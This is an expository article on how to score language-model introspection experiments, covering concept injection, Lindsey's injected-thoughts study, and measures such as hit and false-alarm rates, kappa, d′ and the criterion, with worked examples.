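# Scoring introspective accuracy in language models with signal detection and metacognitive sensitivity measures

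## What an introspection experiment records

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a user asks the model what is going on inside it, it usually gives a fluent answer. A small body of experiments now tests whether such answers are true. Researchers in this field define introspection as a model's ability to report accurately on its own internal state.

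The scoring methods come from psychology. Signal detection theory began as a way of evaluating radar and later became a theory of perception, as Morales recounts in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*. It treats a yes-or-no judgment as a decision based on noisy evidence, and it separates how well the evidence distinguishes signal from noise from how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes. Measures of metacognitive sensitivity similarly assess how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. To calculate any of these measures, someone other than the model must know the right answer.

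### Why a self-report needs an independent fact

Without such a reference, a true report and a merely plausible one get the same score. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, adds that a model which claims to notice something every time would then score as well as a model that really notices. Even a correct report may not be evidence of introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that accurately describes itself as a transformer-based language model, which it may have learned in training without inspecting its internal state. Lindsey therefore also requires grounding, meaning that the description would change if the internal state were different.

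It is very hard to check a human subject's introspective report against the mental state it describes. Mckilliam, in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, notes that many people think introspective errors are difficult or even impossible to detect. Morales describes a frightened dental patient, under a powerful anaesthetic, who yelps and reports intense pain before the dentist has touched them. The patient cannot settle whether the report is right by introspecting again, and the dentist has no easy way to correct them. A psychologist can change what a person sees or hears but, as Ferrara points out, cannot set one specific representation in the person's head and then ask about it.

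An experimenter with access to a language model's internals can set the state that the model is asked to report. The ground truth is then, in Ferrara's phrase, "imposed rather than inferred". The alternative is to measure a state that is already there, using a probe (a simple readout fitted to the model's internal numbers). However, the rating questions that *Don't Ask* (2026) examines displace the state that the probe measures.

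### How concept injection works

The main technique for imposing a fact is concept injection. A model processes text through a stack of stages called layers, computing long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

The experimenter first needs a list of numbers that represents a concept. They run the model on text about the concept, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the activations recorded on neutral text. The difference is called a steering vector because adding it while the model writes pushes the output towards the concept. It makes sense to check this effect before relying on the vector. *Latent Introspection* (2026) confirmed that its "cat" vector made the model start talking about cats unprompted, and only then used the vectors for injection.

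The second step is the injection itself, which *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) writes as

$$\mathbf{h}'_{\ell} = \mathbf{h}_{\ell} + \alpha \mathbf{v}_c$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{v}_c$ is the vector for concept $c$. The injection strength $\alpha$ multiplies the vector before the addition.

In a simplified example where an activation has three numbers instead of thousands, adding the concept vector (0.6, 0, −0.8) at a strength of 2 to the activation (2, 1, 2) gives (3.2, 1, 0.4).

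Strengths cannot be compared directly across papers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, scale each vector to length 1, then multiply it by both $\alpha$ and the length of the original activation. The activation in the toy case has length 3, so under their rule the same nominal strength of 2 gives (5.6, 1, −2.8), a change three times as large. Experimenters also inject in different places. For some of its tests, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injects only at the tokens of a single sentence.

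In the last step, the experimenter asks the model, "Was anything injected?" The correct answer is yes in an injection trial, where the experimenter has altered the model's activations, and no in a control trial, where the activations are unaltered.

### Lindsey's injected-thoughts experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published in 2025. The full prompt is in the appendix to his paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In the prompt, a person introduces themselves as an interpretability researcher and tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on 50% of trials, with the rest as controls. The model replies "Ok." The person then asks whether the model detects an injected thought on trial 1 and, if so, what the thought is about.

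The concepts were 50 words, including dust, trumpets, secrecy, bread and algorithms. For each word, Lindsey recorded the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about {word}", just before the model's reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. He injected the resulting vector at the same layer, from the blank line before "Trial 1" to the end of the model's answer.

Nobody knew in advance which layer or injection strength would work, so Lindsey tested layers spaced roughly evenly through each model at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for every combination of model, layer and strength. At low strengths, the models typically reported nothing. At high strengths, they became absorbed in the concept. For example, one reply with the "vegetables" vector injected was that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". At still higher strengths, the models often produced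 garbled text.

A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply met four conditions:

1. It answers the question affirmatively, so that the model claims to notice an injected thought.
2. It identifies the injected concept correctly.
3. It reports the detection before the injected word has appeared in the reply.
4. It is coherent, with no garbled text or hallucinations.

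The third condition matters because the vector continues to affect the model while it writes. The model can write the concept word before reporting an injected thought, then infer the thought from its own text. In one reply, the model denied any injected thought, described its mental state as feeling like its "typical amphitheaters", stopped, and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters. The trial fails because an outside reader could have identified the concept from the text alone.

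Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 met all four conditions on about 20% of injection trials at its best setting, which was a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and a strength of 2. Lindsey counted 0 false positives over 100 control trials for all production models, the versions that Anthropic released to users. The two Opus models are from 2025, some of the others are older, and Lindsey ran the tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so the rates are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

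The two headline numbers also measure different things. A control trial counts as a false positive if the model claims an injected thought, whatever word it names, but an injection trial counts as a success only if it meets all four conditions. If Opus 4.1 noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, the trial was scored as a failure, so the 20% is a lower bound on how often the model noticed something. It is also the highest value in a grid of results, and picking the highest value tends to overstate performance. The procedure does not guarantee the zero false-positive rate found in the production models. Some "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusals, often claimed injected thoughts when there were none.

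### What one trial leaves behind

When Lindsey injected the concept "secrecy" into Opus 4.1, the model replied that it noticed what might be an injected thought, perhaps about concealment, hiddenness or privacy, but was uncertain whether the thought was really injected. The reply contains a tentative yes, a concept close to the target word but not identical to it, and an expression of doubt. Some experiments also record the probability of each possible answer. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes anything, and an experimenter with access to the model can read these probabilities.

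| What the trial leaves | The fact that settles it | What a score of it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | Whether the experimenter injected anything | Detection |
| A named concept | Which vector the experimenter injected | Identification |
| A stated confidence | Whether the yes or no was right | Insight into one's own accuracy |
| Token probabilities for yes and no | Whether the experimenter injected anything | Detection, on a graded scale |

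Noticing an injection and naming the injected concept need separate scores, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which stand for no known concept. When these matched the size of a concept vector at strength 8, the model still noticed an injection in 9 of 100 trials. The words it offered on such trials included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", and he found no pattern in them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) credits Lederman and Mahowald with similar evidence from open models, which can detect an anomaly and then make up what it was. A score that requires both noticing and correct naming cannot distinguish such a model from one that noticed nothing.

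The reference fact is also more certain for detection than for identifying the concept. The experimenter knows that they added a vector, but they have to assume that it means "dust" to the model and nothing else. Lindsey lists this assumption among the method's limitations.

Some experimenters restrict the model's answers to get a cleaner record. One prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tells the model to start its answer with 1 for no injection and 2 for an injection. Zou and colleagues inject at one of ten labelled positions in the text, or nowhere, and ask the model for the position or "none". They take whichever allowed answer scores highest at the first output position, before the model has written anything. This means nobody has to grade free text and the model can't read back its own output, but the answer doesn't name a concept. Ferrara records more by asking five questions about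 each intervention (whether the computation changed, how sure the model is, where the change occurred, what kind of thing changed, and what the change took away) and planning a separate score for each.

### Type 1 and Type 2 judgments

Confidence is the easiest of these records to misread. A Type 1 judgment is about the thing asked, and a Type 2 judgment is about whether one's own Type 1 judgment was right. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) describe a Type 1 table as comparing the observer's responses with the state of the world, and a Type 2 table as comparing the observer's confidence with whether those responses were correct. They trace the idea of the Type 2 table to Clarke and colleagues in 1959.

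"Was something injected?" is a Type 1 question because the answer depends on whether an event, the injection, occurred. It may sound metacognitive because that event is inside the model. Morales treats human introspection the same way: "am I in pain?" calls for a detection judgment that can be right or wrong, and confidence in that judgment is separate. If a model answers "no, and I am 95% sure", the "no" is Type 1 and the 95% is Type 2. On a control trial the answer is correct and the confidence is justified, but on an injection trial the answer is a miss and the confidence is misplaced.

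In factual question answering, by contrast, the Type 1 answer contains no self-report. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra, 90% sure", "Canberra" is the Type 1 answer and the 90% is a Type 2 report about the model itself. The wording of a question doesn't reliably show which type of answer it asks for. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the prompt "Do you know the answer to the following question?", which takes a yes or no, as the injection question does. But the answer is a Type 2 judgment about the model's own knowledge, and it is checked against whether the model gets the question right.

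So two papers can both claim to measure introspection but share no quantity, if one reports Type 1 scores from injections and the other reports Type 2 scores from trivia questions. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), covers both kinds of work under the heading of metacognition. That is reasonable for a survey, but it doesn't make their scores comparable.

Researchers also disagree about whether noticing an injection counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues think the behaviour is consistent with generic anomaly detection and want evidence of a separate second-order process. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change does count if the report depends on that change, reaches the answer by an internal route, and is more than the change's direct effect on the model's wording. The yes-or-no data are Type 1 under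 either view.

Confidence ratings can also be used to calculate Type 1 scores, which causes most of the confusion. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can tell items they imagined from items they were shown, and uses each confidence rating in two scores. For the Type 1 score, the rating gets a plus sign if the model judged the source internal and a minus sign if it judged it external. The score measures how well these signed ratings separate imagined items from perceived ones. The Type 2 score measures how well the unsigned ratings separate correct judgments from incorrect ones.

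This choice matters a good deal in one of Ferrara's results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial, so its answers carried no information. But its confidence was lower on injection trials than on control trials, with an AUROC of 0.647. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. This is a Type 1 result because it concerns whether anything had changed. The Type 2 result for the same ratings depends on which answer the model gave. If it always answered "no", it was less confident on exactly the trials it got wrong, and the Type 2 AUROC is also 0.647. If it always answered "yes", it was less confident when it was right, and the AUROC is 0.353, below chance.

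## Counting hits and false alarms

If the experimenter asks only whether anything was injected, every trial ends in one of four ways. On an injection trial, yes is a hit and no is a miss. On a control trial, yes is a false alarm and no is a correct rejection. Suppose two invented models each go through 100 injection trials and 100 control trials, with these results:

| | Model A says yes | Model A says no | Model B says yes | Model B says no |
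|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 injection trials | 40 hits | 60 misses | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| 100 control trials | 2 false alarms | 98 correct rejections | 40 false alarms | 60 correct rejections |

The hit rate is hits divided by injection trials, and the false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by control trials. Model A has a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Model B's rates are 80% and 40%.

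Neither rate means much alone, because a model can get a perfect hit rate by always saying yes or a false-alarm rate of zero by always saying no. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) gives an example from outside introspection. Language models that were checking chains of reasoning for errors raised fewer false alarms when the context already contained an audit and repair. They might have become less likely to flag anything, so the experimenters ran the same conditions on 929 chains that did contain errors. One model did become less likely to flag both kinds of chain, but its false-alarm rate fell by 6.5 percentage points and its hit rate by only 1.2, from 96.9% to 95.7%.

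Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, points out that the two rates and the proportion of positive cases together determine every other score calculated from the four cells. Testing for statistical significance also requires the number of trials. Readers can therefore calculate whichever score they prefer if a paper reports both rates and both trial counts.

### Four ways to combine the rates

The raw success rate, or accuracy, is the share of all trials that the model gets right. Some injection papers instead use "success rate" for a share of the injection trials only, as with the 20% for Opus 4.1. The difference score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate.

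Cohen's kappa compares the raw success rate with the rate expected from a model that says yes equally often but at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{raw success rate} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_e$ is the accuracy expected by chance. Model A says yes on 42 of its 200 trials, or 21%. If it gave those yes answers on randomly chosen trials, it would be right on 21% of the injection trials and 79% of the control trials, which averages 50%. Its kappa is therefore (0.69 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.38.

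| Score | Model A | Model B | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 69% | 70% | 50% with equal numbers of trials |
| Difference score | 38 points | 40 points | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 70% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0 |

A model with no information about the injections says yes equally often on trials with and without an injection, so its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate, whether both are 5% or 95%. Chance is therefore 0 for the difference score and 50% for balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is half the difference score plus 50%, so the two measures always rank models in the same order.

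Powers calls the difference score informedness, and many machine-learning papers write it as TPR − FPR, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It appears as "corrected accuracy" in *BRAND*, a database of how well people recognise brands and logos.

### How the mix of trials changes the score

Model B is slightly ahead on all four scores, but only because half of the trials are injections. If the experimenter changes the proportion and both models keep the same hit and false-alarm rates, the results are:

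| Share of trials with an injection | Raw success, A | Raw success, B | Kappa, A | Kappa, B | Difference, A | Difference, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.16 | 38 | 40 |
| 50% | 69% | 70% | 0.38 | 0.40 | 38 | 40 |
| 90% | 46% | 78% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 38 | 40 |

The raw success rate moves because it is a weighted average. If $\pi$ is the share of injection trials, $H$ the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, it equals

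$$\pi H + (1 - \pi)(1 - F)$$

When injections are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on correct rejections, so a model that rarely says yes scores very well. Model A's 92% accuracy is barely better than the 90% a model would get by always saying no.

Kappa corrects for chance, so a model with no information always gets 0, but a kappa above 0 still depends on the proportion of injection trials. Model A's kappa is nearly three times Model B's when 10% of trials are injections, but less than half of Model B's when 90% are. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, explain that Cohen designed kappa to measure agreement between two judges, though standard software packages now offer it for scoring classifiers. They show that when the classes are very uneven, a worse classifier can get a higher kappa than a better one.

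In an injection experiment, the experimenter chooses the proportion of trials that contain an injection, and that proportion can be extreme. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports injections of 821 concepts into a Qwen model, against 30 control trials. With one injection per concept, a model that always answered yes would be correct on 821 of 851 trials, or 96%. The paper avoids this problem by reporting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

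The difference score stays the same only if the model's behaviour stays the same. Lindsey's prompt labels every trial as trial 1, so the model has no earlier trials from which to learn the true proportion. But the prompt also states a proportion, which may make the model more or less likely to answer yes.

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) argue in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* for using the correlation between the true labels and the answers instead of the difference score. When half the trials are injections, the correlation is 0.47 for Model A and 0.41 for Model B, the opposite order from the other four scores. But the correlation also depends on the proportion of injections. At 90% injections, Model B leads by 0.28 to 0.24. This is a good reason not to use the correlation to compare experiments with different proportions of injections.

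The mix does matter to someone who has to decide whether to believe a particular yes. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models check medical physics calculations, includes a formula for the share of alarms that point to a real error. In the notation above, it is

$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1 - \pi) F}$$

With equal numbers of trials with and without an injection, 95% of Model A's yes answers are correct, compared with 67% of Model B's. If only one trial in 100 had an injection, those figures would fall to 17% and 2%. Model B would then be nearly useless for detecting injections, even though its difference score would be the same.

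### What the two-point lead assumes

Model B leads 40 points to 38. With 100 trials of each kind, random variation could easily produce a gap that small. But even if the rates were exact, the ranking would depend on an assumption about how the models reach their answers.

Powers interprets the difference score as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than a guess. On that reading, Model B gives an informed answer on 40% of trials and guesses yes on two thirds of the rest. On the 100 injection trials, it gives 40 informed yes answers and guesses yes on 40 of the other 60, for 80 hits. On the 100 control trials, it gives 40 informed no answers and guesses yes on 40 of the other 60, for 40 false alarms. Model A gives an informed answer on 38% of trials and almost always guesses no on the rest.

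The difference score treats every trial as either known or a complete guess. If the evidence inside a model comes in degrees, Model A may have evidence at least as good as Model B's but a higher threshold for saying yes. The difference score can't show whether this is the case, because it counts a rise in false alarms from 2% to 12% the same as a rise from 30% to 40%.

### Requiring the right concept as well

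The joint score is the share of injection trials on which the model both reports an injection and names the right concept. It can't be higher than the hit rate, and it can be much lower. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, models from the Qwen and Llama families often detected an injection but guessed the wrong concept, and apples were a common wrong guess.

Lindsey's summary measure in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* goes one step further. He subtracts the false-alarm rate from the joint score, although only the joint score takes account of which word the model names. Suppose that Models A and B each name the right concept on three eighths of their hits:

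| | Hit rate | Joint score | False-alarm rate | Difference score | Lindsey's net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 15% | 2% | +38 | +13 |
| Model B | 80% | 30% | 40% | +40 | −10 |

The net score understates detection. It is lower than the difference score by exactly the share of injection trials on which the model noticed something but named it wrongly. For Model B, the gap is 50 points, which makes its net score negative even though its difference score is positive.

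It is also too strict as a measure of identification. The corresponding false alarm on a control trial would be a false claim that names the concept under test. In the helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 4, the most common false claims were about an apple or an elephant, and neither word is among Lindsey's 50 test concepts.

A positive net score is therefore good evidence that a model can detect injections. Lindsey reports that the helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 made false claims but still had significantly more correct identifications than false positives. For a production model with no false positives, the net score equals the joint score. A score at or below zero is harder to interpret. Lindsey found that no base model (a model trained only to continue text) had a net score above zero, and concluded that later training is key to strong introspective awareness.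 That conclusion may be right, but a base model could detect injections fairly well and still get a negative score if it made many false claims and often named the wrong concept.

The difference score and the net score can be far apart, as in one of Lindsey's side experiments. He asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without telling it about injections. It said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, a difference score of +22 points. Only 2 of the 50 injection trials (4%) suggested awareness of the injected concept, so the net score, which Lindsey did not calculate, would be 4 − 20 = −16 points.

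### Detection rates in base and trained models

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, keep these quantities apart. They define four rates:

| Rate | Share of which trials | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Injection trials | Report an injection |
| False-positive rate | Control trials | Report an injection |
| Introspection rate | Injection trials | Report an injection and name the right concept |
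| Forced identification rate | Injection trials with a pre-written opening | Name the right concept |

The first two measures are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and the third is the joint score. For the fourth, the experimenters begin the model's answer with a statement that it has detected a thought, and the model then names the concept. This separates the model's ability to name the concept from its willingness to report an injection. The experimenters credit a model with introspective awareness only if its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate.

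Most of their experiments use Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. They inject at layer 37 with a strength of 4, and run 100 injection trials for each of 500 concepts, made up of Lindsey's 50 and another 450 from 20 categories. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers. They vary the trial number in the prompt from 1 to 10, and the false-positive rate of 0% holds only within that range. With "Trial 30" in the prompt, the model reliably produces a false report of a thought about apples. Control trials therefore need the same wording as injection trials, including the trial number.

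Two versions of Gemma show why a hit rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. The base model reported an injection on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4, but also on 42.3% of control trials. The instruct version, which was trained as an assistant, averaged 38.2% on injection trials across the 500 concepts and reported no injections on control trials. At a strength of 4, the base model's hit rate is slightly higher, but its difference score is −2.7 points, compared with +38.2 for the instruct version. This negative score is better evidence against detection in a base model than Lindsey's net scores, because both of its terms count the same event, a reported injection.

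Macar and colleagues compared published checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training to find out which stage makes the difference. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. The SFT checkpoint had many false positives and did not distinguish injections from controls, while the DPO checkpoint had almost no false positives and a moderate detection rate.

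They then trained the SFT checkpoint further in several ways, using 5,000 of these pairs, and also tried DPO directly on the base model:

| Training | Difference score (points) | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another contrastive method, with a KL penalty | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
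| DPO with chosen and rejected shuffled at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| SFT on chosen responses | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on chosen responses, with a KL penalty | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| SFT on rejected responses | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO with chosen and rejected swapped | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting from its starting point. SFT on chosen responses with this penalty has a better joint score than the official DPO checkpoint (4.8% versus 3.5%), but its difference score is more than 25 points worse.

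The reason is that the joint score doesn't include control trials. A difference of −15.6 means the false-alarm rate is 15.6 points above the hit rate. Every joint success is also a hit, so the hit rate must be at least 4.8%, and the model therefore claims an injection on at least 20.4% of control trials. The official DPO checkpoint makes almost no false claims, so its hit rate is about 10%.

A model that says yes freely can score joint successes without detecting the injection, because once it has said yes for any reason, the injected vector can supply the right name. Macar and colleagues point out that it is no surprise a model can write "bread" after someone adds a "bread" vector in a late layer. If the SFT model said yes on 24% of injection trials and the vector supplied the name on a fifth of those, that alone would give the 4.8%. Similarly, the shuffled version of DPO has a difference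 score close to zero, but its joint score matches the official DPO checkpoint's.

The choice of score therefore affects the paper's claim that preference training produces this ability and SFT does not. Standard DPO still ranks first on the joint score, but SFT on chosen responses also appears to improve on the official SFT checkpoint, from 1.7% to 4.6%. The difference score shows no such improvement. The positive result for DPO also depends on its settings. On OLMo, raising β, which controls how DPO weighs the preference pairs against the starting model, lowered the difference score from +14.4 to −0.3. On the Gemma base model, the best of three β values gave only +4.6.

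The large negative scores need a separate explanation, because a model with no information should score about zero, not −15. The injection may make these models less likely to say yes. The grading could also contribute, because GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count any incoherent answer as a no, and a strong injection can garble the text. Control trials have no injection, so this garbling lowers the hit rate without changing the false-alarm rate.

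## Separating sensitivity from willingness to say yes

On the difference score, Model B leads Model A by 40 points to 38. Signal detection theory assumes that evidence for an injection comes in degrees and that a model says yes only when the evidence passes a threshold. Under these assumptions, Model A is well ahead on the same four counts. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the evidence distinguishes trials with an injection from trials without one, and the criterion (c) measures where the threshold lies.

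### The model behind d′

Suppose that each trial gives the model a single number, x, for how strongly its internal state suggests an injection. Nobody observes x, so its zero and its unit are free choices. The equal-variance Gaussian model then assumes the following:

1. On control trials, x follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. On injection trials, x follows a bell curve of the same width, but with a mean of d′.
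3. The model says yes whenever x is above a threshold, k.

The false-alarm rate F is the share of the control curve above k, and the hit rate H is the share of the injection curve above k. The function z converts these shares back to distances. It takes a share and returns the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(84%) is about 1. By symmetry, z(16%) is about −1. In a spreadsheet, the function is NORM.S.INV.

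For the control curve, z(F) = −k. For the injection curve, whose mean is d′ higher, z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the two means, d′/2, to the threshold:

$$c = k - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A positive c means that the model's threshold for saying yes is above the midpoint. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same two formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study when language models decide to act, and they credit the theory to Green and Swets (1966).

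The second assumption is the most doubtful for injection experiments. A person's evidence varies from trial to trial because the nervous system is noisy. Given the same control prompt twice, a language model computes essentially the same activations, so its control answers vary mainly because it samples words at random. On injection trials, the concept also changes, which could easily make the injection curve wider than the control curve. The formulas above do not account for this difference, and one cannot detect it from a single pair of rates.

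### Why Model A overtakes Model B

Applied to the two invented models, the formulas give:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 2% | −0.25 | −2.05 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| Model B | 80% | 40% | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 | −0.29 |

Model A has better evidence and a much higher threshold. The order changes because z stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise in false alarms from 2% to 12% lowers d′ by 0.88, while a rise from 30% to 40% lowers it by only 0.27.

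Each measure is right if its own account of the evidence is right. The difference score fits a model that either knows the answer or guesses, so a greater willingness to say yes adds the same number of points to both rates. On the Gaussian account, a reluctant model that relaxes its threshold gains many hits for few false alarms at first. The two accounts therefore disagree about what would happen if the thresholds moved:

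| Change | Hit rate if the model knows or guesses | Hit rate if evidence is graded |
|---|---|---|
| Model A relaxes until its false-alarm rate is 40% | 78% | 94% |
| Model B tightens until its false-alarm rate is 2% | 42% | 17% |

The experimenter can't tell which account is right from one pair of rates per model, because each account has two adjustable quantities and so both fit the pair perfectly. The experimenter needs several pairs from the same model with the same injections. These can come from prompts that make the model more or less willing to say yes, or from graded answers such as token probabilities.

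Some of the prompts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* come close to such a test. In the "skeptical" prompt, Macar and colleagues told the model that only 20% of trials had an injection, when the true share was 50%, and instructed it to be conservative. But the ordinary prompt had already produced no false alarms, so a stricter prompt could not lower the false-alarm rate. A prompt that encouraged yes answers strongly enough to produce false alarms would have been more informative.

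Two other prompts gave a clearer result. One asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, and the other described injections as strong associations "on the tip of your tongue". Both prompts raised the false-alarm rate and lowered the hit rate in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Changing the threshold for saying yes would move both rates in the same direction, so it can't explain this result alone. The models were worse at telling injections from controls under these prompts, whichever score is used.

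Some evidence also bears on whether detection is graded. Macar and colleagues built a series of artificial vectors running from the average undetected concept to the average detected one and beyond. The detection rate rose along an S-shaped curve and passed 50% slightly beyond the average detected concept. The Gaussian model predicts such a curve if the evidence grows steadily along the series. A threshold model, in which each answer reflects either a true detection or a guess, also predicts one if the chance of true detection rises gradually.

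Dong and colleagues found a response pattern closer to a step in a different task. They asked open models whether a tool would help, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and computed how much it would help on a scale from −3 to +3. Yes answers became much more common between −1 and 0, but no model said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A step function predicted held-out answers as well as a smooth curve did. The score describes the question and not the activations, so this doesn't prove that the models' internal evidence is all-or-nothing, but it is a reason to test the Gaussian assumption in language models before relying on it.

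### What the criterion depends on

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy and need opposite corrections. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models call a tool when they should, Dong and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. The Gemma model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the Phi model called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two were about equally good at distinguishing cases that needed the tool from cases that didn't, so the Gemma model should call it more often and the Phi model less often.

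The criterion c is harder to compare across experiments than d′ because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and the experimenter controls the distance between them. Suppose a stronger injection doubles Model A's d′ to 3.60 while its threshold stays at k = 2.05. Its false-alarm rate stays at 2% and its hit rate rises to 94%. Its c falls from 1.15 to 0.25, although the model still says yes at the same level of evidence. So a fall in c across injection strengths doesn't show by itself that a model has become more willing to say yes. A rise in the false-alarm rate on identical control trials is better evidence.

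The criterion also includes any preference for one answer word. To measure this, Dong and colleagues reversed their question, for example to "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant act. A model reluctant to act should say yes more often to the reversed question, but a model that favours the word "no" will say no to both. For four of the 16 models tested this way, including three from the Qwen3.5 series, the preference for "no" explained nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious after the correction.

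An injection experiment could use the same check by asking on half the trials whether the model's processing is free of injected thoughts. If a model answers no to both versions, its denials under the standard question are weak evidence that it detected nothing.

### Rates of 0% and 100%

The formula for d′ breaks down when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z(0%) is minus infinity and z(100%) is infinity. Injection experiments run into this constantly, since many models never claim an injection on control trials. Researchers commonly use one of two corrections:

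- The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of trials, for both kinds of trial. It applies whether or not a rate is extreme, so it pulls every rate slightly towards 50%.
- The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials of that kind. It leaves all other rates alone.

A model with 10 hits in 50 injection trials and no false alarms in 100 control trials roughly matches Lindsey's best result for Claude Opus 4.1. The log-linear correction changes the hit rate to 10.5/51, or 20.6%, and the false-alarm rate to 0.5/101, or 0.50%. The corrected d′ is −0.82 + 2.58 = 1.76. The 1/(2N) rule gives 1.73.

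The two rules agree closely here, but both results depend heavily on the number of control trials. With the same 10 hits in 50, and no false alarms however many control trials there are, d′ is:

| Control trials | d′, log-linear | d′, 1/(2N) rule | d′ if the false-alarm rate is at its 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.80 | −0.19 |
| 50 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
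| 1,000 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 1.91 |

The corrected d′ rises down the table because the correction gives a smaller false-alarm rate when there are more control trials. If two laboratories test the same model and both find the same hit rate and no false alarms, the one that runs ten times as many control trials can report a much higher d′.

The last column uses the highest false-alarm rate that the data leave plausible. For 100 control trials this is 2.95%, the true rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. For N trials it is roughly 3/N. At 2.95%, d′ is only 1.05. The data set no upper limit on d′, because the true false-alarm rate could be one in a million. The corrected value of 1.76 therefore depends on a convention for filling in a number that the experiment did not measure, and a paper that reports it should also give the number of control trials and d′ at the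 upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

A single false alarm in 100 lowers the log-linear d′ from 1.76 to 1.35 and the 1/(2N) version from 1.73 to 1.48. The gap between the two values also widens, because the 1/(2N) rule no longer corrects anything.

None of these values is a true detection d′ for Opus 4.1, because Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model also named the right concept. The formula assumes that hits and false alarms come from the same yes-or-no decision. If Opus 4.1 had noticed an injection on 20 of the 50 trials and named the concept correctly on half of those, its log-linear d′ for detection would be 2.33.

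The same mismatch can make an uninformed model look worse than chance. Suppose a model says yes on 10% of trials, whether or not a concept was injected, and names the right concept in a fifth of its yes answers on injection trials. Its detection d′ is 0, but using the joint score of 2% as the hit rate gives −0.77.

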